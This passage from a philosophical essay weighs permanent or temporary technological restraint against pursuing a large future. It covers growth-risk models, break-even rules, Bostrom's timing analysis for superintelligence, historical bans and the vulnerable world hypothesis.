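Much also depends on whether governments spend sensibly on safety. If governments don't, the authors acknowledge, faster growth may not reduce the risk and could increase it. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early version of the paper, one commenter argued that rich countries may still develop dangerous weapons because they fear their rivals. More wealth would not remove that fear. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world run by transformative AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, and in that model faster growth raises the chance of extinction.

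Thorstad criticised an earlier model, by Aschenbrenner alone, in which consumption created the danger. He argued that the gravest risks come from technology, and that spending on safety may not help if the protective technology is dangerous too. The first objection doesn't apply to the later model, because its hazard rises directly with technology. The later model avoids the second only by assuming that enough spending will always reduce the risk.

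Transition risk changes the result most. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave the examples of a laboratory doing advanced work on viruses and an AI with unknown but immediate effects. If each experiment carries its own risk however quickly the next one follows, the pace of progress has no direct effect on the total risk. If running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous, slower progress can be safer. If all the danger comes from developing new things, a complete halt is the safest path. In a model of this kind by the economist Charles Jones, a government with *γ* above 1 weighs the costs and benefits and eventually chooses to stop, which leads to a plateau.

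A real society faces both kinds of risk. In the December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. As 2PM quotes them, it is above zero whenever there is any state risk. But they count risk over an infinite future, so even a tiny state risk eventually outweighs a large transition risk. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book on AI, reports that he considers the state risks before advanced AI low compared with the transition risk from creating it. This is a large part of why he thinks fast progress in computer hardware is undesirable.

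### Would a halted civilisation collapse?

A reader replied to H.F. that civilisation can't stand still because it is not yet sustainable. The Roman and Chinese empires seemed stable and then collapsed after a few hundred years. The reader thought that without further progress, our civilisation would eventually collapse too, through climate change, nuclear war, exhausted resources or political extremism.

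The empires are weak evidence about humanity as a whole. Their governments fell, but people went on farming the same land, often under new rulers. The argument from resources is stronger, because an industrial society that uses up its fuels and ores needs substitutes. But some substitutes already exist. A society could replace coal with solar and nuclear power without inventing anything, so this argument supports spreading existing technology at least as much as developing new technology.

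Population growth could cause similar trouble. Malthus, an eighteenth-century economist, expected population to outgrow the food supply. Bostrom (2009) writes that Malthus would eventually be right if human social and economic conditions stayed as they are. Bostrom's example is the Hutterites, a religious community whose women have nine children on average. The community grows even though many members leave. A group of 10,000 that doubled every 25 years would outnumber everyone now alive in about 490 years. Torres avoids the problem by stipulating a steady 8 billion people. An actual small future would need low birth rates in every group, or some way to limit births. If numbers kept doubling, new technology would only postpone the problem.

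H.F. mainly replied that collapse differs from extinction. People have recovered from collapses before, and some would probably survive even a full nuclear war, whereas a hostile AI would probably kill everyone. H.F. would therefore prefer a guaranteed collapse to a more than 5% risk of extinction from AI.

Another participant asked how many nuclear wars humanity could survive if one came every 200 years. If each had a 1% chance of killing everyone, ten or eleven wars would carry as much risk as a single gamble with a 10% chance of extinction, and they would take about 2,100 years. Recovering from a disaster would also be dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924, when the yearly risk may have been much lower. Humanity would then have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biological hazards again, and with enough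 repetitions one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

The reply is also of limited use to someone defending a small future that is both long and good, because they have to show that a society that halted technology could avoid collapse. A world that loses and rebuilds its cities every few centuries could last for a very long time without its people living well.

### Holding back only the dangerous technologies

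A society could restrain some technologies without halting all of them. In 2002 Bostrom proposed "differential technological development", which means delaying harmful technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the harmful ones. This changes the order in which technologies arrive, which can matter more than the overall pace.

Suppose that terrorists will be able to make a deadly pathogen in 10 years, that reliable defences will take 30 years, and that the risk of extinction between those dates is 0.5% a year. The total risk over those 20 years is about 10%. If all research went at half speed, the gap would last 40 years and the risk would rise to about 18%. If all research stopped in year 15, the danger would never end, and humanity would have an even chance of lasting another 139 years. Stopping all research before year 10 would avoid the danger,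 but so would delaying only the pathogen by 20 years, which would still let humanity develop the defences and all other technology.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result does not count against such a policy, because it applies only when all technologies speed up or slow down together. They suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging pathogen engineering may well do more to prevent a catastrophic pandemic than changing the pace of all research. They also stress that their argument is not a reason to oppose strict rules on how people use risky technology.

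The two groups of technologies can be hard to tell apart. According to Thorstad, the risk of bioterrorism grows as people get better at synthesising, analysing and distributing biological materials. Vaccine makers need many of the same skills. A ban on the underlying research would therefore weaken the defences along with the threat.

The separation is easier for measures of little use to an attacker. Testing sewage for new diseases, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing for quarantines all reduce the danger from a pathogen without helping anyone learn to make one. Much of this depends more on money and organisation than on discovery, so even a society that had halted technology could do it.

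Asteroid deflection is a harder case because, as Deudney warns, the same technology could turn asteroids into weapons. Thorstad points out that food stocks and other existing measures can't fully protect against a large impact, but that Ord and others still think deflection research would be a mistake. A society could track asteroids for now and start work on deflection only if it found one on course to hit Earth decades later. This would not help against a comet detected only a few months before impact.

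## How much risk would justify giving up the large future?

The answer depends on how much the small future is worth compared with the large one, and on how much stopping would improve humanity's chances. On the total view, hardly any risk is high enough to justify stopping for good, although a small risk can justify a very long wait. On theories that value the two futures about equally, a much lower risk would justify stopping for good.

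### The great downside dilemma

Baum (2014), in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, describes the choice of whether to use a technology that would greatly improve human life but might destroy civilisation. He compares this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, with a one-in-six chance of dying. Baum expects most of his readers to refuse, because their lives are worth far more to them than the money. But someone who was sick and too broke to afford treatment might reasonably accept. Whether to play therefore depends on both the odds and how bad life would otherwise be.

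Baum thinks humanity has already faced this dilemma. In 1945, some of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried that testing it might ignite the atmosphere. They thought the chance was exceptionally small. Their report on the question still called for further work, but the test went ahead.

Baum's examples of future dilemmas include cooling the planet by putting particles in the stratosphere. The particles fall out within five or ten years, so if a war or pandemic stopped people from replacing them, temperatures would rise quickly while people were still coping with that disaster. Baum thinks civilisation might endure ordinary global warming but collapse under such rapid warming. If so, he writes, it may be best not to use the particles, no matter how painful ordinary warming would be or how unlikely an interruption is.

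That sounds extreme, but it makes sense if humanity could survive the warming and still go on to a large future, because people would be giving up only some centuries of comfort. Giving up a technology that the large future requires is a much greater sacrifice. Baum makes a similar point about the film *Transcendence*, in which people shut down a mostly benevolent AI and lose the internet with it. He writes that one could argue they should have kept the AI, because losing their electronics might severely limit what civilisation could ever become.

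People in a good small future are like the comfortable reader who refuses to play. But on the total view they are in the desperate player's position, however well they live, because the prize is so much larger than anything they have.

### A break-even rule

Let extinction be worth 0 and the large future 1, so that the small future is worth the value ratio *v*. Let *p*_S be the chance of securing the small future through permanent restraint, and *p*_L the chance of reaching the large future by going on. The expected value of restraint is then *p*_S*v*, and the expected value of going on is *p*_L. Restraint is better when

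*v* > *p*_L/*p*_S

Suppose that restraint has a 90% chance of securing the small future, while going on has a 50% chance of reaching the large one and otherwise ends in extinction. The threshold is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The table compares three of the ratios from population ethics with this threshold. Its last column gives the risk of extinction from going on at which the two choices would be equally good, which is 1 − *p*_S*v*.

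| Value ratio | Expected value of restraint | Expected value of going on | Better choice | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−16 (total view) | 9 × 10^−17 | 0.5 | Going on | Almost exactly 100% |
| 0.5 (logarithm of the number of lives) | 0.45 | 0.5 | Going on, narrowly | 55% |
| Nearly 1 (average view, ignoring background lives) | Nearly 0.9 | 0.5 | Restraint | Just over 10% |

The last break-even risk is about 10% rather than zero because restraint also has a 10% chance of failing. In one example, Baum asks whether to launch an AI that has a 50% chance of killing everyone if humanity otherwise has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. Restraint then has only a 40% chance of success, so the threshold is 1.25, and restraint would be the better choice only if the small future were more than 1.25 times as good as the large one.

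In another of Baum's examples, launching an AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone and a 50% chance of doubling the population without making anyone's life worse. If value is proportional to population, launching the AI and not launching it have equal expected value, and a 51% chance of success would justify the launch. Baum leaves open whether humanity should reason this way. Most people would presumably want much better odds, which suggests that they don't think a doubled population is worth twice as much, or that they dislike risk.

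The rule also assumes that each policy can lead only to extinction or to the future it aims at. But going on without restraint might leave humanity with a small future, perhaps because space travel proved too hard. If there were a 20% chance of this, in addition to the 50% chance of a large future, the threshold would rise from 0.56 to about 0.71. A large future might also turn out badly. If the only added possibility were a 10% chance of a large future as bad as the good one is good, the threshold would fall from 0.56 to about 0.44, and a ratio of 0.5 would be enough to justify restraint.

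Restraint might also break down and lead to a large future. On the total view, this possibility would matter more than everything the ban was meant to protect. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that a later generation would break the ban and safely settle space would be worth about 10 million times as much as a guaranteed billion good years on Earth.

### Waiting instead of stopping

Humanity could also delay a dangerous technology until it was safer. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) opens with an apparent argument against delay. He estimates that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars, and supposes that 10 billion people could live around each. Humanity would then lose more than 10^13 potential lives for every second it delayed settling the supercluster, or about 10^29 if most minds ran on computers.

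Yet Bostrom concludes that utilitarians who want to maximise total wellbeing should put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas realistic delays would last for years or decades. He calculates that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

To see where such a figure comes from, suppose that the large future would last *T* years and produce the same value in each of them. Humanity has a chance *p* of reaching it, and a delay of *d* years would raise that chance by *Δ*. The delay is worthwhile if (*p* + *Δ*)(*T* − *d*) is greater than *pT*, which means that

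*d* < *TΔ*/(*p* + *Δ*)

If *T* is a billion years and *Δ* is 0.01, the longest worthwhile delay is 10 million years when the delay makes success certain, and almost 20 million when *p* is 0.5. A larger *T* would justify a longer delay. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, writers who cite Bostrom's title typically mean the loss from never expanding into space, not the loss from expanding late.

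The 10-million-year figure leaves out what might happen to humanity while it waits. Let *h* be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and suppose that safety research reduces the risk of using the technology by a fraction *r* of its current level each year. On the total view, the best time to stop waiting is when the risk has fallen to about

*h*/(*h* + *r*)

Waiting is worthwhile only until another year of it adds more danger than it removes. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its level each year. If the yearly chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, humanity should wait about 170 years, until the risk is down to 9%. If that chance is one in a million, it should wait about 850 years, until the risk is 0.01%. If safety research is also a thousand times slower, the best wait is about 170,000 years. People living during that wait would have much the same lives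 as people in a small future.

But if research did nothing to reduce the risk, and nothing else was likely to, the total view would favour going ahead at once, even with a 99% chance of extinction. It supports restraint for as long as waiting improves the odds, and permanent restraint only if the large future is practically unattainable or would probably be worse than nothing.

Someone who thinks the small future is worth almost as much as the large one would want to keep the ban until humanity was at least about as likely to survive without it as with it. If safety research eventually achieved that, even this person might agree to end the ban.

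Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of launching an advanced AI. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The formula above gives an acceptable risk of about 3% if other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction and research reduces the AI risk by 3% of its level each year. Binder adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept even greater risks, because they have less time to wait.

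### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom already allowed in his 2003 article that person-affecting views might favour faster technological development. People alive today can benefit from a technology only if it arrives before they die, so they have to balance the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works this out for AI far more capable than people. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, it gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

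(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That figure comes from the break-even rule, with a value ratio of 40/1,400, or about 0.03, and a 100% chance that restraint succeeds. The ratio is low because people now alive might live very long, and it doesn't count people who might exist later. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each person's life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

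Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day. A patient might wait for a better surgeon, but would die of the disease if the wait were too long.

He then asks how long people should wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

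(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*)

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1 in 40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. This is almost the same as the formula for the total view, except that each person's chance of dying has replaced humanity's chance of extinction. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% of its level each year, the total view recommended waiting for 170 or 850 years. Bostrom's model recommends launching at once, because any risk below 69% is already low enough.

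The table gives some of his results. The last two columns discount future years of life by 3% a year, to represent people who care less about what happens to them later.

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk of 20% | Starting risk of 50% | Starting risk of 80% | 50%, with discounting | 80%, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Never launch | Never launch |
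| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Wait 14 years | Wait 29 years | Wait 76 years |
| 10% | Wait 8 months | Wait 9 years | Wait 14 years | Wait 11 years | Wait 16 years |
| 50% | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |

When safety isn't improving, discounting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 97% to about 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. When safety improves quickly, the best delay is a few years with or without discounting.

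In other versions of the model, the rate of safety progress changes over time. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after researchers have built a superintelligent system but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore tends to favour a pause of a few months to a few years at that point. If researchers can also test the system, the best plan is to base the timing of the launch on the results.

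People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so giving extra weight to the worst off generally favours an earlier launch. Bostrom also considers the view that a life is complete at about 70, which would instead justify longer delays. He suspects that people find this view attractive mainly because old age now brings illness and loneliness.

A small future could weaken this whole argument if it offered long lives without superintelligence. If ordinary medical research would let people alive today live for 700 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 50%. Bostrom gives a similar example in which ageing is about to slow by 90% without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then be no worse for people than waiting less than 10 years is now.

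### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't imply any particular policy. Even so, Clark (2026) summarised the argument in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 445* as "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". A reader in the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* had predicted that people would cite the paper as general support for moving faster, although its calculations left out most of the moral and practical problems.

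The most common complaint in that discussion was that existing people care about more than their own years of life. Many want their children to be happy and humanity to continue. Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He said it was worth studying because it might be part of a more plausible view, and added that governments in practice do far more for their present citizens than for people in the distant future. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and the surveys of public attitudes to extinction support it. Even a calculation about the interests of people alive today should therefore include their preference for humanity to continue.

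Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. Imposing a much greater risk on them for their own good would be a form of paternalism he rejects. He thinks the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population should be required, but not of everyone, since that would amount to a ban. Unlike the patient in Bostrom's analogy, who chooses whether to have the surgery, a company that launched a dangerous AI would be choosing for everyone.

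The model also leaves out how the deaths are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. On that reading, an AI that was certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would be worth launching, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Hardly anyone would accept this. A defender could reasonably reply that giving everyone the same chance is fair in a way that sacrificing some people for others is not, but then total years of life cannot be all that matters.

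Several readers pointed out that some outcomes are worse than death. For instance, a small group might use AI to dominate everyone else permanently, and advanced medicine could keep the victims alive. If there were a 20% chance of a fate as bad as the 1,400 good years would be good, the highest acceptable risk of extinction would fall from 97% to 57%.

These objections undermine the 97% figure more than the basic point that permanent restraint can be a loss even for people who don't care how many lives the future contains. The size of that loss depends on whether superintelligence is the only way for people alive today to live much longer. Another reader complained that Bostrom treats progress in biotechnology as a side case and doesn't estimate how likely it is.

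### Wealth or survival

A technology might make people richer without making them live longer. Bostrom summarises *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by Charles Jones, in which a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

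A simplified version shows why. Suppose that AI makes everyone about 10% richer each year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. People can stop at any time and keep what they have gained, so they should continue only while another year's growth is worth a 1% chance of losing everything. Suppose also that a year of life is now worth six times what a person consumes in a year. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should run the AI for 40 years. They would then be about 55 times richer, but the total risk of extinction would have been 33%. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%.

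This resembles Baum's point about the desperate gambler, and also Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, in which people become more cautious as they grow richer. On this reasoning, a comfortable society might choose something like a small future because its members are satisfied.

But Jones finds that people should accept a much greater total risk if AI also reduces death rates. Extra years of life need not lose their value as quickly as extra possessions do. Someone with nine houses may have little use for a tenth but may still want another decade of life.

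### Risk aversion

The break-even rule compares policies by expected value. A risk-averse person might instead square the probability of the good outcome, as in the earlier comparison between a large future and extinction. Restraint is then better when *v* is greater than (*p*_L/*p*_S)². With the earlier chances of 90% and 50%, the threshold falls from 0.56 to 0.31, so someone with a value ratio of 0.5 would now choose the small future.

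On the total view, squaring the probabilities makes almost no difference. Going on would still be better unless its chance of success was below about one in 100 million. Restraint would be better at the original odds only if the probabilities were raised to about the 63rd power. Someone that cautious would value a 90% chance of any benefit no more than a guarantee of about a thousandth of it, which is hard to defend as a general attitude to risk.

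The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that risk aversion can favour extinction because the future might be worse than nothing. That possibility is a reason to choose the small future only if restraint makes terrible lives less likely, and a ban enforced by a cruel government might make them more likely.

People can also be cautious by valuing each extra year of life less than the one before. Bostrom's 2026 paper includes this, using a rate from health economics. Without discounting, it would lower the highest acceptable risk in his simple model only from 97% to about 93%. That rate is arguably too mild, because someone with these preferences would accept a coin flip between immediate death and living about 2.6 times as long. But the supposed benefit in this model is so great that even someone who would refuse the flip unless it offered more than 1,000 times as long would accept a 30% risk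 of death for 1,400 years of life.

### Tiny chances of vast value

The total view can also recommend giving up a good future for a tiny chance of a better one. If the small future is worth 10^−16 times as much as the large one, a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the large future is worth about eleven times as much as a 90% chance of the small one. Philosophers call this reasoning fanatical, and many regard it as a reason to doubt expected value, the total view or both.

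Bostrom makes a similar claim about reducing risk. He calculates that even if his estimate of 10^52 future lives has only a 1% chance of being right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Haggstrom recalls writing in a 2016 book that he felt extremely uneasy that politicians might take such a claim literally as a guide to policy.

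One response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold, such as one in a million. People could then choose the plateau over a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of the large future. This helps only when the chance of reaching the large future is below the threshold. If continuing to develop technology has a 50% chance of reaching it, the total view still favours continuing over permanent restraint.

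Ignoring small probabilities can also make people reckless. Suppose scientists run a million experiments, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing extinction. Each risk falls below the threshold, but together the experiments have a 39% chance of killing everyone. A society could avoid this by applying the threshold to the whole series, but it would then have to decide which experiments belong together.

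Another difficulty, shown by the 1945 bomb test, is that the first estimate of a small risk may be wrong. Bostrom points out that most of the danger may come from a possible mistake in the analysis. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that they have made a serious error, and a 1% chance of disaster if they have, the real risk is about one in 100,000. Estimates of success can be wrong in the same way. Nobody can calculate the chance of a large future precisely enough to distinguish one in a quadrillion from one in a trillion, so a decision that depends on that difference is poorly supported.

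### Uncertainty between theories

As Moorhouse and MacAskill's discussion showed, an average of several theories depends on how one puts them on a common scale, and that choice can reverse the decision about restraint.

Suppose that someone is 60% confident in a theory with a value ratio of 1, and 40% confident in the total view. If the large future is worth 1 on each theory, the average ratio is about 0.6, which is above the threshold of 0.56, so this person should choose restraint. If the small future is worth 1 on each theory instead, the large future is worth 10^16 on the total view, and even one-in-a-trillion confidence in that view would be enough to justify rejecting restraint. Neither way of scaling the theories is obviously right.

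Bostrom mentioned an alternative to his critics, telling them that the person-affecting view might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". In such a parliament, each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates bargain. One reader replied that a faction of Bostrom's own parliament seemed to have staged a coup. The criticism is fair, because a calculation based on one faction's view is not yet a compromise among all of them.

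The delegates might well agree on a long but temporary ban. Those representing the total view would lose little by waiting. Those who value the two futures equally would avoid the gamble while it remained dangerous. Those representing people alive today would lose the most, but the others could offer them more research into ordinary ways of extending life. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that such progress would make longer delays better for existing people.

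A permanent ban would be much harder to agree on. The total view's delegates would give up almost anything else to prevent it. The delegates who value both futures equally would lose little by letting a later generation reconsider, provided that generation went ahead only if the technology had become safe. The bargain therefore requires a ban that is strong enough to last for centuries but that people could still lift afterwards.

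## Could restraint be kept up, and could it be undone?

For a ban to last for centuries, people who had no part in making it must obey it. If the ban is also meant to keep a large future possible, some of those people must be able to lift it.

### Giving up whole fields

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known modern case for such a ban in an essay for Wired (2000). He proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics, and limiting the pursuit of the knowledge behind it. He argued that future products of these fields might copy themselves, so a single accident could spread without limit. A small group might also be able to make them with little more than knowledge, whereas a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large factories. Joy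 thought any shield against such products would be about as dangerous as the products themselves.

Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which an international treaty banned in 1972. He argued that countries could check on each other under similar treaties, though people and companies would lose some privacy, and scientists would need the courage to report violations. The example is less encouraging than he suggested, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran a huge secret weapons programme.

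The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) pointed out that nanotechnology consists of countless separate projects making things smaller for different reasons, so a government could not close it like a single programme. Giving up biotechnology would mean abandoning treatments for people with cancer. A broad ban would also drive research underground and leave it to the least responsible people, such as terrorists. Kurzweil accepted only "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which engineers might agree, for instance, never to build machines that can copy themselves in the natural environment.

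The claim about underground research seems too strong. Sandberg notes in *Differential Technology Development* that bans affect research and business more than they affect the use of a technology, because most researchers work openly and want funding and prestige. A terrorist group would struggle to replace a worldwide scientific community. Kurzweil is right that people would accept narrow bans more easily, but a narrow ban does little to keep the future small and may become harder to enforce as related sciences advance.

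### Does everything possible eventually get built?

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), is roughly that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if nobody works on a technology directly, general progress in instruments and understanding may eventually make it so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough, or people may reach the same capability by another route.

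The conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even while other research continued. A permanent ban on one technology would be an example of the second if it kept people from ever gaining the capability by any means. The conjecture is only about which capabilities people gain, so it could still be true if people knew how to settle other stars but stayed at home.

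Sandberg supports it with old ideas that people eventually carried out. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by rotating screw, and helicopters followed a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who looks for fulfilled predictions will find them, while a feasible machine that nobody built may leave no trace.

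History also contains very long delays. The flying shuttle, a simple device that speeds up weaving, appeared in 1733, after people had been weaving for about five thousand years. But a delay can't refute the conjecture, since someone may still build the missing technology later. That makes the conjecture hard to test, but less threatening to a small future than it sounds. If people developed a banned technology only after a hundred million years, the conjecture would be true, but the ban would still have been a great success.

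Belief in the conjecture may help make it true. If every government expects its rivals to build a weapon, each has a reason to build it first. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who warn that when influential people believe technology drives history, their belief "has real consequences".

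The conjecture does not apply to a complete halt, such as Torres's plateau, because development has stopped. This makes it more stable than a narrow ban in one respect, since the forbidden technologies never get easier to develop, but persuading people to accept a complete halt is far harder.

### What people have given up so far

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint has worked. His survey in Verfassungsblog, *Paths Untaken* (2022), includes nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States have started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Such cases are easy to miss because rejected weapons get less attention than the ones armies built. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though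 many still need study.

Past restraint is the strongest evidence when the technology was tempting. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* therefore looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The table's first three estimates of value come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, which covers up to October 2023. The other cases come from Maas and Sandberg.

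| Technology | Who held back | How long | What it was worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight | Governments, after scientists and campaigners opposed experiments | Since 1974, with more research after 2006 | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century |
| Nuclear power | Some countries, including Italy and Germany | Since 1964 at the earliest | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year |
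| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | Drug companies and ethics boards, in most cases | Since 1974 | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives during the covid pandemic |
| Guns in Japan | The Tokugawa shogunate | About 250 years | Great in war, much less in peacetime |
| Weather weapons | Parties to a 1977 treaty | Nearly 50 years | Little, because they were unreliable |
| Lasers designed to blind people | Parties to a 1995 protocol | About 30 years | Probably modest, since armies can use lasers that dazzle |
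| Human reproductive cloning | Most countries | Nearly 30 years | Little, because few people want it |

Some of the restraint is impressive. According to the Red Cross, the laser protocol was the first ban since 1868 on a weapon of military interest that armies had not yet used in battle. But the longest bans tend to be doubtful examples. The shogunate mostly licensed and limited guns rather than abolishing them, and it faced no serious foreign enemy for most of that time. Sandberg questions two other famous examples, the Chinese bans on sea trade and the Ottoman ban on printing. The Chinese policies changed in purpose and strictness over the centuries, and there is little evidence that the Ottomans ever had a comprehensive ban.

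The large sums in the table are also hard to interpret because whoever developed a technology would not necessarily have received all of its benefits. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, puts the cost of cooling the planet at $1–10 billion a year, a thousandth of the benefit. But a country that paid for the cooling would share that benefit with the rest of the world. Similarly, a company that finished its covid vaccine a month sooner would have saved many lives but might not have sold many more doses. Korzekwa considers this the main reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation.

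It is also hard to tell why a technology was delayed or abandoned. Maas counts the decline of early electric cars as a delay caused by culture, because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries surely mattered too. AI Impacts lists nanotechnology as a case that might deserve study, yet the self-copying machines that Joy feared may have been too hard to build. If so, their absence is not evidence that people can restrain themselves. Maas replies that observers often make the opposite mistake, deciding afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

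The failed bans Sandberg describes help show what makes a ban last. Canada prohibited margarine from 1886 to 1949, mainly to please dairy farmers. The American government tried to limit strong encryption in the 1990s, but people could copy the code too easily. Decades of drug laws have held back scientific research on the drugs without stopping their use. None of the bans Sandberg examines was completely effective, but he concludes from such cases that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one authority makes and enforces the decision.

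A ban that not everyone follows is often good enough. If Italy closes its nuclear plants while France keeps building them, Italy still avoids most of the risk of an accident on its own soil. But nine states have nuclear weapons even though others abandoned their programmes, and even one user might be too many for a technology that could destroy humanity. Korzekwa raises this concern about AI.

### From decades to millennia

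Several of these bans have lasted about 50 years, but that is little evidence that they will last the next 10,000. A ban with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would have a 61% chance of lasting 50 years, but only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000.

Combining cases provides only limited evidence about how long bans can last. Suppose that ten independent bans had each lasted 50 years without failure. If the collapse rate were 0.6% a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing that record, yet only about one ban in 400 would last a millennium. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, a ban would need a collapse rate of about 1 in 14,400 a year. Ruling out a higher rate with the same 95% confidence would take some 43,000 years without failure, added up across many bans, and the actual record is shorter and contains failures.

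These calculations assume that the chance of collapse stays constant, but it might fall as a rule becomes part of people's identity. AI Impacts mentions dietary restrictions as another possible kind of restraint, and some of these have lasted for thousands of years. They are better evidence than any arms treaty that people can pass down a prohibition for a very long time. However, a ban on a dangerous technology needs almost everyone to comply, whereas a food rule can survive even if only a faithful minority keeps it.

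Humanity could also restore a ban after it collapsed. It might spend a century building a forbidden technology, become afraid of it, and give it up again. A small future could therefore outlast any particular ban, if lapses were rare and humanity survived each one.

### Watching everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom tries to work out what it would take to prevent even one fatal lapse. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put it back. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Banning nuclear physics would not have kept the secret for long, because physicists would have wondered why their field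 was banned. Governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and punish possession severely, and many cities would probably have burned anyway.

The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is a world with limited powers of policing and global government, and people with varied motives, including a few who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in global output for over a decade. He treats the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

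Ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose that one person in a billion tries to use such a weapon each year. In a population of 8 billion, that makes eight attempts a year. If police stopped 99% of them, one would succeed about every 12 years. To have an even chance of preventing every attack for 1,000 years, police could miss only one attempt in 11,500.

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to deal with black balls would require real-time surveillance of the whole world, which in some cases would have to be in place before anyone invented the weapon. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while computers check the recordings for signs of danger. He stresses that this does not settle whether such a system would be desirable. Narrower measures might help with some threats. For example, a few closely watched companies could make DNA to order, so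 that nobody needed a machine at home to make it.

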